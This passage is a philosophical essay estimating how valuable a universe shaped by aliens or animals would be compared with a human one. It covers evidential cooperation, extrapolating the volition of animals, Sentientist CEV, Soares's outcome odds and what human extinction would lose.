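Someone who thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong might still act on it, because the stakes would be so high if it were right. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* reports a version of this argument by William MacAskill and colleagues. The FAQ accepts that relying on such an argument would be uncomfortable if we were almost certain that our choices cannot matter in this way, but denies that we should be that certain. Johannes Treutlein has proposed a related wager, on which we should act as though our choices are evidence about agents who are not exact copies of us. A reader of Finnveden's second essay points out that these agents might still share our values, in which case the wager would give us reason only to promote those values.

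One agent's choice might also be evidence about another's, but not the reverse. For example, Alice's choice might give her evidence about Bob's, Bob's might give him evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's might give him evidence about Alice's. If Alice helps Bob because her choice is evidence about his, she should expect Bob to help Charlie for the same reason, and she gets nothing. If she instead helps Charlie, whose choice is evidence about hers, she should expect Bob to help her. The FAQ tentatively recommends helping Charlie, but we do not know where real aliens would fit into such a pattern. If they already know everything about us, our choices may give us no evidence about theirs.

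It may also be unclear what cooperation requires. The table above has one row for acting alone and one for compromising, but a real civilisation would have many more options, and aliens might not choose a matching one. Unpublished work mentioned in the FAQ argues that this makes evidential cooperation irrelevant. The FAQ describes a more hopeful possibility, in which many civilisations make the same general commitment to help those they are cooperating with and leave the details until they know more.

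A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* objects that many people may not care much about events they can never see or affect. The respondent concedes that this would limit the argument's practical importance. In the earlier example, if we valued only our own region, we would lose 0.2 by compromising and gain nothing from what distant aliens did.

People who do care about distant events may have no idea whether their actions make those events better or worse. One reader of the FAQ gives the example of an action that has a 90% chance of having no distant effects, in which case its expected value is 10²⁰. If it does have distant effects, its expected value might be anywhere from −5 × 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹. The overall expected value is therefore between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, so even its sign is unknown. The FAQ answers that our choices might have these effects whether or not we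 try to cooperate.

### Which of these reasons raise R?

Wei Dai suggested dividing successors into "directly good" ones, who do things we value with our part of the universe, and "indirectly good" ones, whose control of our part is connected with better outcomes elsewhere. Christiano found the distinction useful and was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors, but he thought the distinction could become unclear if decision theory explains some of our ethical intuitions. Only directly good successors increase R.

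Suppose R is 0.1, and we can choose between giving our region to aliens and taking a gamble with a 30% chance of human CEV and a 70% chance of an empty universe. The gamble is worth 0.3 and the alien universe only 0.1, so we should take the gamble if we ignore everything outside our region. Now suppose that giving aliens control is evidence that distant civilisations will do things worth 0.25 to us. Giving them control is then worth 0.35, so we should do it. R is still 0.1, because the aliens in our region would build the same universe in either case.

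R is therefore a break-even probability for such gambles only if we leave out any cooperative benefits elsewhere. Some numerical estimates measure only those benefits, not how good an alien universe would be. Oesterheld thinks acting on evidential cooperation is about as valuable for his values as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources without it, and the two civilisations in the earlier example gain about 1.45 times as much by compromising.

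The FAQ also quotes a rough guess by Christiano that working out what evidential cooperation recommends, and building an AI to do that, might be 20% as good as building an aligned AI. He later said this seemed too low. The guess is about the value of the whole plan, including what distant civilisations might do, so it is not an estimate of R.

Valuing the aliens' success for its own sake increases R, because that success adds to the value of their universe. Suppose a judge values an alien universe at 0.05 for its happiness and knowledge, and adds 0.1 because the aliens' wishes are fulfilled. If the human universe stays at 1, R rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

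R can also be higher if the aliens themselves practise evidential cooperation. A species that acted alone would create a universe worth 0.1 to us in the earlier example, but one that compromised with distant civilisations like ours would create a universe worth 0.8. If half of all species would compromise, the average would be 0.45. If humanity acted alone, R would then be 0.45 instead of 0.1. If humanity compromised as well, its universe would be worth 0.8 and R would be about 0.56.

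## Extrapolating the volition of animals

Aliens who could build starships would already have thought a great deal about what they wanted, but chimpanzees have not. Anyone who estimates R for chimpanzees therefore has to decide how to derive a plan for billions of galaxies from a chimpanzee's mind. A superintelligence could satisfy the wants that living chimpanzees already have, uplift a chimpanzee and ask what it wants, or wait for chimpanzees to evolve into a species that could answer for itself, and each method would produce a different universe.

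### Three ways to extrapolate a chimpanzee

Chimpanzees want ripe fruit, grooming, sex, company, and safety from leopards and hostile neighbours. If a superintelligence gave living chimpanzees what they already want, they would live very comfortably in a forest. Many males also want high rank, which they cannot all have in the same group. The superintelligence could give each male his own group, with robots that behave like chimpanzees in the lower ranks. But chimpanzees have no desires about other galaxies, so almost all of the reachable universe would stay empty. On a linear view of value, R would be very close to 0 however happy the chimpanzees were.

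Uplift means raising a chimpanzee's intelligence to the human level or beyond while keeping its motivations. An uplifted chimpanzee could think of uses for the Andromeda galaxy. A male who cared mainly about rank might want a galaxy of admirers, and a female who cared mainly about her friends and daughters might want billions of close families. The value of the resulting universe could therefore depend heavily on which chimpanzee someone uplifted.

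The order of the improvements matters too. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues that giving people power before wisdom could easily wreck them, even if the giver only fulfilled their preferences. Some teenagers, for example, might commit to foolish philosophies for ever if they could. A chimpanzee that could edit its own mind before it had much judgement might get rid of its capacity for grief the day after its infant died, and never again care enough about anyone to want it back.

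If chimpanzees evolved for millions of years instead, their descendants might build a civilisation whose members could reflect for themselves. They would have gone through the same filter as any spacefaring aliens, so they would probably be good at cooperating and teaching. They might also differ from today's chimpanzees as much as we differ from our common ancestor with them. R could then be about as high as for aliens that started out as social apes. But this is hardly an extrapolation of what chimpanzees want, because today's chimpanzees would contribute their genes to the result while their wishes would have little effect on it. A chimpanzee mother wants her infants to live, for example, but natural selection would work partly through the deaths of many of them.

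Uplift has a milder version of the same problem, because the animal that answers may no longer be the one we meant to extrapolate. Moret draws on work by other philosophers to argue that an animal could survive even radical enhancement, but only if it gained its new abilities gradually and kept its old ones, along with its memories and many of its basic desires and relationships. A sudden jump to superintelligence would meet few of these conditions.

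### Animals have no opinion about becoming wiser

Yudkowsky defined CEV as what humanity would want, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so it depends partly on people's wishes about the extrapolation. For example, Fred's hatred is excluded from his extrapolated volition because he hopes to outgrow it. Chimpanzees probably have no wishes of this kind.

A male chimpanzee might attack a rival in the morning and groom him in the afternoon. Perhaps the attack was a lapse and the grooming shows what he really values. Or perhaps he really wants to dominate his rival, and grooms him only to avoid a fight he might lose. A man could tell us which side of himself he would rather be rid of, but the chimpanzee has no opinion, so whoever designs the extrapolation has to decide. The designer could strengthen the motives he acts on most often, the ones that give him most pleasure, or the ones that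 would survive if he fully understood how his rival felt. Depending on that choice, the extrapolated chimpanzee might try to dominate others or make peace with them.

In an old LessWrong discussion, one person concluded that asking for the CEV of a dog or a roundworm is a mistake, like asking for the GDP per capita of an object in pure mathematics. Another thought the worm was an easy case, because extrapolation would hardly change its goals. Either might be right about worms. Chimpanzees and dolphins are harder cases because they learn a great deal and have conflicting motives, so there is more to extrapolate, but they give us almost no guidance about how to do it.

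Watching how animals behave does not solve this problem. A third person in the discussion noted that small fish in their natural surroundings act much as if they were trying to survive and breed, yet fish in tanks find unusual ways to kill themselves. An animal's behaviour is a fairly good guide to what it wants in the environment where it evolved, but no animal had to decide how to use a galaxy in that environment.

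Human values are incomplete too. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* questions whether anyone can be sure that extrapolating human wishes leads to a single end point. It argues that evolved moral intuitions clearly rank some outcomes, such as the killing of all humans, but leave many others unranked. Many complete sets of values are therefore consistent with these intuitions.

This problem could be much worse for a chimpanzee than for a human. Suppose there are six possible universes, and a human's intuitions already rank five of them. The sixth could go in any of six places, so reflection has to select one of six complete rankings. If a chimpanzee's motives rank only two of the universes, reflection has to select one of 360.

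Tomasik objects in *CEV* that even after choosing which minds to extrapolate, there are astronomically many ways to do it, and they could give wildly different results. He was writing about humans, whose intuitions he describes as a thousand random shards left by evolution and upbringing. Emphasising some of these over others might change the outcome drastically. One reader replied that the output is not completely arbitrary, because the various versions of CEV could produce only a small part of all possible values. This is a reasonable defence of human CEV, but it is weaker for animals, because their motives rule out fewer possible values.

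An estimate of R for chimpanzees therefore depends on the extrapolation method as well as on the chimpanzees. If three methods gave 0.5, 0.05 and 0, a judge who weighted them equally would get an average of about 0.18, but nothing she could learn about chimpanzees would show that equal weights were right. If kind people designed the method that gave 0.5, the high figure might reflect their kindness more than anything in a chimpanzee's mind.

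### Would chickens want a universe of chicken feed?

In another old forum thread, someone asked whether to include chickens, rats and dolphins when extrapolating values. Another participant objected that chickens don't seem to have much of an ethical system, and that if a superintelligence took their values into account alongside ours, the result would contain some important human values and "a lot of chicken feed". The person who asked replied that we don't know that there shouldn't be. Which minds we extrapolate determines much of the result, and it isn't obvious that human minds are the right ones.

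The objection creates a dilemma for extrapolating a chicken's volition. If we add nothing to the chicken's mind, it will want feed, dust baths and safe places to roost. Giving it enough understanding to have views about art or justice requires us to decide where those views come from, and the result may be a mostly human mind that keeps a few of the chicken's preferences.

Extrapolating a chicken's volition might not lead to a universe full of feed. A hungry chicken wants to eat, and one that has eaten enough wants something else. It has no wish for feed to exist in places it will never visit, or for the universe to contain as many chickens as possible. There are about three chickens for every person, and roughly as many chickens as galaxies humanity could affect. If each chicken received a galaxy, it would use a few square metres of it. A superintelligence that filled the rest with feed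 would itself be choosing to treat the chicken's appetite as a goal for the whole universe.

That makes chickens easy to satisfy without harming anyone else, but it also means that a universe shaped only by their present wants would contain very little. A hedonist would be glad that 25 billion chickens were content but would still think almost all the potential happiness had been wasted.

### Would dolphins or chimpanzees create a good future?

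In January 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, discussed these cases with another user of the forum. The user first asked whether AI companies should try to build virtuous or obedient AI systems. Habryka thought current methods had approximately no chance of producing an AI whose own values would lead humanity to a glorious future, so the user asked how well the values of other minds would do.

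They began with a brain upload, a computer copy of someone's brain. Habryka expected a great future if he uploaded himself, cautiously made himself smarter and took time to reflect. He was also fairly optimistic about uploading a random human, if someone chose a reasonable way to make the upload smarter. But he did not expect a good future for humanity if someone took an alien life form and sped up its mental development by subjecting it to extreme natural selection and enlarging parts of its brain.

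The user then asked about uploads of a dolphin, an octopus and a chimpanzee. Habryka's best guess was that the dolphin and the chimpanzee would both be "quite bad", though he thought a lot depended on how the process worked. He did not give a separate answer for the octopus. He said a dolphin is probably far from having preferences about how to become smarter or which changes to its mind would be safe, and that these preferences greatly affect how the mind develops. He guessed that value is fragile enough that humans would not be very happy with a world ideal for these animals, but was only about 75% confident.

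That figure leaves a 25% chance that humans would be fairly happy with the animals' world, but it doesn't measure how good either outcome would be, so it is not an estimate of R. If the happier outcome were worth 0.5 and the other 0.01, R would be about 0.13. If the other outcome were instead worth −0.2 because it contained a lot of suffering, R would be slightly below 0.

The user noticed that Habryka seemed to think that different humans would end up in similar places while aliens almost certainly would not, and asked why. Habryka said that a full answer would take many pages but gave four reasons for trusting human uploads:

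- People usually have good game-theoretic reasons to share the future with those who could have been uploaded in their place.
- Such reasons have also given humans deep instincts for justice and fairness, which have a decent chance of growing into concern for everyone.
- People have occasionally done horrendous things, but most choose to live good lives and care for their families, and much of the harm they do comes from scarcity.
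- Habryka's own money and influence came largely from a community that trusted him to use them well, and he wants to honour that trust by acting for humanity's values and not just his own.

An uploaded chimpanzee that understood game theory would have the same reason to share with other chimpanzees, so the first argument doesn't show that humans would be more generous. The argument favors humans mainly because those left out of the upload, and the judge, are human too. It also requires the upload to keep its agreement to share once it is too powerful to punish. Even if it did, sharing power among many chimpanzees would make the universe good by human standards only if chimpanzees wanted things that are good by those standards.

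The argument from instincts separates humans from other animals better. Experiments have found helping and reciprocity in several species, but the evidence that animals object to unfairness is weak. If concern for everyone grows out of a sense of fairness, humans have a clear advantage.

Scarcity also explains much of the violence between chimpanzees, who fight over food, mates and territory. An uploaded chimpanzee with a galaxy to live in would have less to fight about, though rank would still be scarce, as status would be for humans. But scarcity does little to excuse factory farming, which rich societies practise on a huge scale and which Moret describes as causing immense suffering for the almost negligible benefit of taste.

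Habryka's point about trust is a good reason to prefer him, or someone like him, to a random person with no obligations to anyone. It is weaker evidence about human nature, because people who take power by force may feel no such obligation.

I think his best reason for trusting humans was his earlier point that an upgraded human keeps their human preferences even if nobody understands what those preferences are. This gives humans a huge advantage over any animal if the judge uses human standards. But the advantage comes from similarity, and humans would still have it if chimpanzees were kinder than we are.

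Another participant in the discussion ranked the minds that might become superintelligent. A very careful humanity came first, followed by the most careful individual human, a random philosophy professor and a random human. Next came an octopus or chimpanzee civilisation that had somehow become wise enough not to kill itself with AI, then an individual octopus or chimpanzee, and finally a current AI model. The participant thought each step down was a real tragedy, except perhaps the first.

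The ranking puts octopuses and chimpanzees together, although chimpanzees are far more closely related to us. If that is right, chimpanzees gain little from being our near relatives. The ranking also puts a civilisation above an individual of the same species, which fits the idea that building a civilisation requires cooperation. However, the participant was giving an intuition and admitted to being confused about many of the issues.

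The same participant saw some hope that advanced octopuses would keep a vast nature reserve for humans. The octopuses would have to care more about the creatures they had met than about the countless others they could create. Otherwise they would probably give our share of resources to beings they found more interesting. The participant guessed that perhaps 1% of individuals from social species would stay nice in this way. This hope applies only if the octopuses share a universe with humans. Even then, a reserve of one galaxy would matter enormously to the people in it but, on a linear view, would barely change R.

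### When a mind defers to humans

A disagreement about AI in late 2025 shows how much such comparisons depend on how the extrapolation is done. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that choosing between the CEV of the company's language model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be "a pretty close call". Yudkowsky replied that the model had come no more than one millionth of the way to matching the human. Hubinger explained that he had imagined extrapolating one individual and making it more intelligent, whereas ordinary CEV extrapolates a population. He also expected the model to defer to a reasonable extrapolation of human wishes. Habryka objected that, by that standard, a rock with the words "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better. Yudkowsky had meant a procedure that used only the model's own preferences. He thought that with a more generous procedure,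 adding about 30 bits of information to the model, roughly enough to tell it to carry out humanity's CEV, would make it equal to humanity, and 31 bits would do the same for a much older and simpler model.

The same thing could happen with a dog. Suppose a dog loves its owner and wants her to be pleased. One way to extrapolate this is to do what would please her on reflection. The dog's universe would then be the same as the owner's, and R might be close to 1 if her values were typical of humanity's. Another way is to give the dog more of what it enjoys about pleasing her, such as praise and walks. The universe might then contain endless simulated owners with no interests except dogs. In the first case, we would learn about the owner from R, but almost nothing about dogs. R might be very different for wolves, which are closely related to dogs but have no owners.

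### Moret's case for extrapolating every sentient being

Moret proposed Sentientist CEV in 2023. Under this plan, a superintelligence would carry out the CEV of all sentient beings, including humans, other animals and any digital minds that can feel.

In his main argument, Moret compares human CEV with two narrower proposals: extrapolating only the volition of the chief executive whose company builds the superintelligence, and extrapolating only the volition of men. After ideal reflection, the executive or the men might decide to care about everyone equally. Most people would still reject both proposals because the risk to those left out would be too great. Moret thinks human CEV exposes animals to the same kind of risk.

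Moret expects the risk to be worse for animals, since people tend to care most about those who resemble them. If men had spent the last century farming and killing women on the scale on which humans now farm animals, we would be less confident that men's extrapolated volition would protect women. He concludes that our treatment of animals should make us less confident about human CEV too. Mistreated humans would also resist or stop having children, while wild animals can suffer for generations without anyone's involvement.

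*I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* gives a different reason for a similar uncertainty. If people rely on AI systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, nobody knows in advance what the solution will be, so it is hard to predict whether it will be good for animals.

### How Moret would extrapolate animals

In Moret's proposal, as in Yudkowsky's, a superintelligence would build a detailed model of each mind and work out how that mind would change if it knew more and thought faster. The animals themselves would not be uplifted or otherwise changed unless the extrapolated volitions called for it. Moret argues that if this is possible for humans, it should be possible for simpler minds too. Every sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones. Squirrels cannot reflect on their values, but humans cannot work out their own extrapolated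 volitions either, so both need help.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks animals are too stupid for their volition to be extrapolated, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing preferences. Humans and squirrels both lack the intelligence to carry out the extrapolation, but only humans have views about what would count as doing it well. Moret accepts that nobody knows what extrapolated squirrels would want and that their preferences might be weird, but replies that they don't have to be predictable to deserve inclusion. A squirrel's wish not to suffer may be clear enough to protect the squirrel, even if the rest of its volition is unclear.

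He also has to decide when future beings get a say. If the superintelligence tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. So at each moment it would act only on the extrapolated wishes of beings that already existed, and would include new ones once they existed. Those already included would have a reason to be careful about creating others, because they would know that anyone they created would gain influence.

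This prevents the superintelligence from choosing whose volitions count, but existing beings could still try to. A species that wanted as many relatives as possible might also gain influence by having them. A reader of Tomasik's essay raised this problem about people who clone themselves, and another replied that the volitions extrapolated before a race to multiply began might rule it out. This would happen only if the beings who expected to win the race did not already have too much influence.

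### Why Arbital leaves animals out

Arbital gives three replies to people who want to include all mammals in the extrapolation. These people could be wrong about how much mammals matter, and if they are right, extrapolated humans will realise it and protect mammals anyway. Extrapolated mammals might have preferences that everyone would regret including. Finally, people disagree about animals, and those who care most about them should expect to use some of their own influence to protect them, instead of having the programmers settle the matter in advance.

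The entry admits that the first two replies would also justify the programmers in extrapolating only their own volition, since including other people could be a mistake and other people's wishes might contain something horrible. The case for including all people but not animals therefore depends mainly on the third reply, that "everyone now alive" is a natural stopping point that people with different aims could agree on without fighting over who gets to rule the world. Animals cannot support the project, oppose it or get angry about being excluded.

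Moret points out that babies and people who have never heard of AI cannot do these things either, yet Yudkowsky would include them. Arbital's reasons for including powerless people are that they will be present in the future, that ignoring them would be unkind, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons apply to animals as well. The other two may be sensible political reasons for including only humans, but they don't show that doing so is fair to animals.

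One could also object that Sentientist CEV would be undemocratic, since most people would probably vote against it. Moret replies that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Animals would be affected, so anyone who relies on a vote of humans alone is assuming that animals have no claim to be represented. He also rejects the argument that extrapolating only humans is better because it is simpler, since extrapolating a single person would be simpler still.

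I find Moret more convincing about fairness and Yudkowsky about politics. A rule can be unfair to the powerless and still be the only one the powerful will accept. A reader of Arbital's entry even doubted that equal weight for all living humans would be the natural compromise. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so they might prefer to fight.

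### Predators, ants and mildly hostile aliens

If predators had a say, they might want to go on hunting. Moret thinks their victims' wishes would prevail, because the desire to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, and a universe full of hunting would have vast numbers of victims. This makes it less likely that Sentientist CEV would lead to astronomical suffering. It is less useful for predicting what else the universe would contain, since prey that agreed to get rid of predators might agree on little else.

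The number of small animals is a harder problem. Moret would include any being with more than a negligible chance of being sentient. In a forum discussion of his proposal, one reader noted that there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every person. If each ant counted as much as a human, human wishes would hardly affect the result. The resources that support one person could instead support many millions of ants, which might give a superintelligence a reason to replace people with ants.

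Moret's answer in the discussion was to weight each being by the probability that it is sentient, multiplied by the strength its interests would have if it were. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ants are sentient, and that if they are, each ant's interests are a millionth as strong as a human's. All ants together would then have a quarter as much influence as all humans. If each ant's interests were a thousandth as strong, ants would have 250 times as much influence as humans. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the choice between them could determine who controls the future. Moret added that extrapolated ants might want something very different from what ants want now, and that a superintelligence would look for a result that respected as many wishes as it could. He thought human extinction was unlikely to be the best compromise but could not rule it out.

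Another reader imagined an old and enormous alien civilisation whose members mildly dislike the existence of other species. We would be safe from the aliens themselves, because none of them cares enough to attack us, they cooperate poorly, and a planet is easier to defend than to conquer. But if there were enough of them, their combined dislike could outweigh our wish to live, and a superintelligence that counted everyone's wishes might kill us on their behalf. If each alien's dislike were a billionth as strong as a person's wish to live, just over 8 × 10¹⁸ aliens would outweigh eight billion people.

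A third reader thought this was a problem for CEV in general, because any majority can outvote a minority. Moret doubted that a superintelligence would often fail to satisfy both sides. It might keep humans out of the aliens' sight, or the aliens might stop disliking humans after reflection.

The thought experiment is most damaging to a version that adds up the strength of everyone's wishes. Under Yudkowsky's original proposal, strong human opposition might block the aliens' wish, in which case the superintelligence would leave us alone. But a minority veto could also prevent a lot of good. If a few million creatures strongly wanted to keep hunting, they might be able to stop the superintelligence from protecting their prey.

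### Fairness to animals and the value of their universe

Moret's argument is about who should have a say, not about whether animals would rule wisely. He says explicitly that Sentientist CEV is not a theory of what goodness consists of, and he concludes only that there are strong reasons in favour of it, which other reasons might outweigh.

Some of those other reasons are risks. A superintelligence designed to care about digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. A mistake that reversed its goals would also be far worse if those goals covered everything that sentient beings care about. Trying to include animals could provoke a backlash from people who wanted human CEV, and leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried. The essay series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* argues that extending an AI's concern to all sentient animals is so difficult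 that people should take a more pragmatic approach to animal rights for now.

A judge can consistently support Sentientist CEV and think that R is very low for every animal species. Suppose she gives human CEV a 95% chance of producing a universe worth 1 and a 5% chance of producing one worth −10, because people might spread suffering animals through space. Human CEV is then worth 0.45 on average. She might value Sentientist CEV at 0.5, because humans would contribute most of the ideas and animals would be able to prevent the worst outcomes, and value a universe shaped by chimpanzees alone at only 0.02. She would then prefer Sentientist CEV to both alternatives, although R for chimpanzees would be about 0.04.

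## Estimates of the value ratio and what they imply for human extinction

Hardly anyone has published numbers for calculating R for aliens. The fullest set is in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, where Soares compares alien CEV with human CEV. Rob Bensinger, who expanded the essay from Soares's draft and their conversations, asked him to sort possible futures into seven classes and estimate the probability of each in several scenarios. In one scenario, humans fully solve the problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In another, a random alien species that has solved the same problem arrives tomorrow, takes over the reachable universe and shapes it to its own goals.

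| Outcome | Definition | Odds for aliens | As a percentage | Odds for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Weak utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 1 | 1% | About 0 |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 40 | 43% | About 0 |
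| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience | 20 | 22% | About 0 |
| Unconscious "meh" | As above, but with little or no conscious experience | 25 | 27% | About 0 |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 5 | 5% | About 0 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The alien odds add up to 92, so an entry of 40 means a probability of 40/92, or about 43%. "About 0" means a probability above zero but below 0.5%.

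Soares describes these figures as very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought longer. One reader compared the exercise to writing fan fiction, since nobody has observed an alien civilisation or a superintelligence. Another replied that the numbers are only a measure of how strongly Soares believes something. That defence is fair, but it means the table adds no evidence about aliens beyond the arguments behind it.

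The result in the human column is nearly true by definition, as a reader pointed out. The reply was that the question gives a baseline for the others. It is also the baseline here, with the human universe valued at about 1.

### From the odds to a value ratio

The classes put futures in order without saying how much better one is than another, so the odds alone do not fix R. Suppose a strong utopia is worth 1, a weak utopia 0.8, a pretty good future 0.5, a conscious "meh" 0.1, an unconscious "meh" 0 and a weak dystopia −0.5. Then

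R = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 + 25 × 0 − 5 × 0.5) / 92 = 21.3 / 92 ≈ 0.23

Now suppose a weak utopia is worth 0.1, a pretty good future 0.001, either kind of "meh" 0 and a weak dystopia −0.001. The same odds give

R = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.001 − 5 × 0.001) / 92 = 1.135 / 92 ≈ 0.012

Both sets of values are illustrative. Soares endorses neither, but both fit his definitions. A "pretty good" universe is as good as one full of fairly happy people. Someone who thinks the best possible minds would get a thousand times as much value out of the same energy will value that universe at about 0.001, while someone who thinks happy human lives are close to the best use of a galaxy might value it at 0.5 or more.

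The two results also depend on different parts of the table. About 94% of the first total comes from pretty good futures, while about 88% of the second comes from the 1-in-92 chance of a strong utopia. Under the second set of values, the result would therefore change a great deal if Soares's "1" were a 3 or a 0.1, and off-the-cuff guesses are least reliable for probabilities that small.

Dystopias also matter more under the second set of values. If a weak dystopia were as bad as a strong utopia is good, R would fall only from 0.23 to 0.20 under the first set, but it would fall to about −0.04 under the second, making an empty universe better than a random alien one.

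A hedonist might need to adjust some of the odds before estimating the ratio. Soares thinks many advanced species may feel nothing, yet he expects most alien universes to be "pretty good" or "meh", so some of his "pretty good" universes may have no conscious inhabitants. If half of them have none, a hedonist would value that half at 0, and the first estimate would drop from 0.23 to about 0.12.

### Do the odds match what Soares says in words?

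Soares also ranks four futures from best to worst: human CEV, humans who never build superintelligence, a random alien CEV, and a random AI with goals its makers did not intend. He has a vague intuition that value drops by a big factor at each step. He guesses that this holds even when excluding sadistic aliens and those who resemble paperclip makers.

There are two such drops between human CEV and alien CEV. If each is tenfold, R is 0.01, which is close to the second calculation. If R were 0.23, each drop would be only about twofold, which few people would call big. So his words fit the second set of values much better than the first.

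He goes further in one place, guessing that alien control loses "orders of magnitude" of value compared with humans who never build superintelligence. His odds don't easily produce a gap that large. For such humans, if they somehow avoid being conquered, he gives odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : about 0, from strong utopia to strong dystopia. These add up to 73, so the chance of either kind of utopia is 60/73, compared with 2/92 for aliens. Even if both utopias were worth 1 and everything else 0, the human future would be worth only about 38 times as much as the alien one.

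Soares may have had the typical alien universe in mind. The median outcome in his table is a conscious "meh", which could easily be worth a thousandth of a utopia or less. But R is a mean, so a 1% chance of at least 95% of the potential value contributes about 0.01 by itself. Anyone who thinks R is far below 0.01 must give a random alien species a much smaller chance of a strong utopia than Soares does, or expect the negative value of dystopias to offset that contribution.

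In the comments, a participant who answered many of the readers' questions argued that capturing even 1% of the future's value is such a narrow target that it would be surprising to reach 1% without also reaching 10% or 99%. On this view, everything below a strong utopia is probably worth less than 0.01 on the scale. If weak utopias, pretty good futures and conscious "mehs" are all worth between 0 and 0.01, and dystopias are rare and mild enough to ignore, R is between about 0.011 and 0.018.

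Another reader thought the scenarios might differ much less than Soares supposed. If value has no upper limit, this reader put the chance of a strong utopia below 1% in every scenario, including the one with aligned superintelligence. If value levels off early, so that a very large number of slightly conscious, drugged humans would come close to the maximum, the reader put the chance above 10% even when humans lose control of their AI. The reader considered both possibilities significant. If value does level off early, R could easily be well above 0.23, since many alien universes would contain enough of something good to come close to the maximum.

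### How much would human extinction lose?

Many longtermists treat extinction as the loss of everything that humanity could have done with the reachable universe. That is right if nobody else would ever use it. Suppose instead that other civilisations would eventually use a fraction f of the resources humanity would leave behind. If the human future is worth 1, theirs is worth f × R, and extinction loses

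1 − fR

If f is 0.8, the loss from human extinction is 20% of the value of the human future when R is 1, 60% when R is 0.5, and 99.2% when R is 0.01. The two values of R from Soares's odds give losses of about 81% and 99%.

When R is small, f has little effect on the loss. If R is 0.01, even certainty that aliens will take every galaxy we leave would reduce the loss only from 1 to 0.99. The loss depends almost entirely on f when R is near 1, and how alien civilisations spread through the universe then becomes relevant to how much money people should spend on preventing pandemics.

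The formula leaves out the deaths of everyone now alive, which would be a catastrophe whatever happened to distant galaxies. It also omits what humans and aliens might gain from one another. Soares thinks much of the value of alien civilisations might come from our meeting them, and he expects the future to be better with alien neighbours even though humanity would then control less of the universe. One reader imagined a trade in which aliens who feel nothing adjust their computers so that the computation produces joyful experience, while humans make an equally easy change that the aliens care about. If meeting us would add 0.05 to the value of other civilisations' universes by our standards, our extinction would also lose that 0.05.

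### Would anyone else use the galaxies?

Nobody has seen any sign of aliens, so estimates of f rely on models. The economist Robin Hanson published a well-known one in 2021. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to Maxime Riché's 2025 series on the subject, quotes Jim Buhler's summary of Hanson's result and of a later model by Tristan Cook. Buhler says that we should expect to meet other expanding civilisations eventually if humanity expands into space, and that they will eventually settle our part of the universe if it doesn't.

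Soares, who credits many of his ideas here to Hanson, gives the reasoning in simple steps:

1. If intelligent life is very rare, humans could have appeared at almost any time when the universe had suitable chemistry.
2. If it is common, expanding civilisations will soon take most of the resources, and no new species can evolve in the places they have taken. Every species that evolves independently must therefore appear early.
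3. Humans do seem to have appeared early, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible.
4. This is weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life is common.

The same reasoning gives a rough minimum distance to the nearest expanding aliens. Intelligence might have evolved on Earth 100 million years sooner if dinosaurs had not delayed it. If expanding aliens were common within 100 million light-years, they would probably have reached Earth before humans evolved, so Soares expects the nearest ones to be farther away than that.

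He concludes that a great deal is still at stake. If the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, he says, our extinction would entirely waste the stars within about 500 million light-years of us. That seems too pessimistic, because aliens travelling at half the speed of light could cross the distance in a billion years, and stars like the Sun burn for about ten billion. Unless the aliens stopped expanding, they would find most of the fuel still there. Distance would mainly delay their arrival rather than prevent it, at least until the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach.

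Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. In that case, f is 0 unless Earth produces another civilisation. Most of the disagreement about f is about how much weight to give that possibility.

### Riché's estimate of 84%

Riché's Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is the claim that other civilisations would take most of humanity's share if we never existed. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, his best guess for f is 84%, based on Cook's simulations, and his cautious estimate is 64%, based on Finnveden's 2019 work. In Finnveden's model, humanity gets about 5% of the reachable universe, and other civilisations would take 64% of that share in our absence.

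These figures depend on how we weigh the universes we might live in. Suppose two kinds are equally likely. In the empty kind, humanity is alone and could use 100 units of resources, which would all be wasted without us. In the crowded kind, there are 1,000 exact copies of humanity, spread far apart. Each copy has neighbours who leave it only 5 units, and they would recover 90% of those units if that copy died out.

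A person who counts only what her own civilisation would do gives the two universes weights of 100 and 5. Others would recover 4.5 of the 105 units, so f is about 0.04. If she also counts what all her exact copies do, because they will make the same choices she does, the weights become 100 and 5,000. Others would then recover 4,500 of the 5,100 units, so f is about 0.88.

Riché's figures are therefore high for followers of evidential decision theory, even in a weak form that covers only exact copies. For causal decision theorists who ignore the copies, he gives upper limits of 1% on Finnveden's model and 50% on Cook's, and says they can probably disregard the hypothesis.

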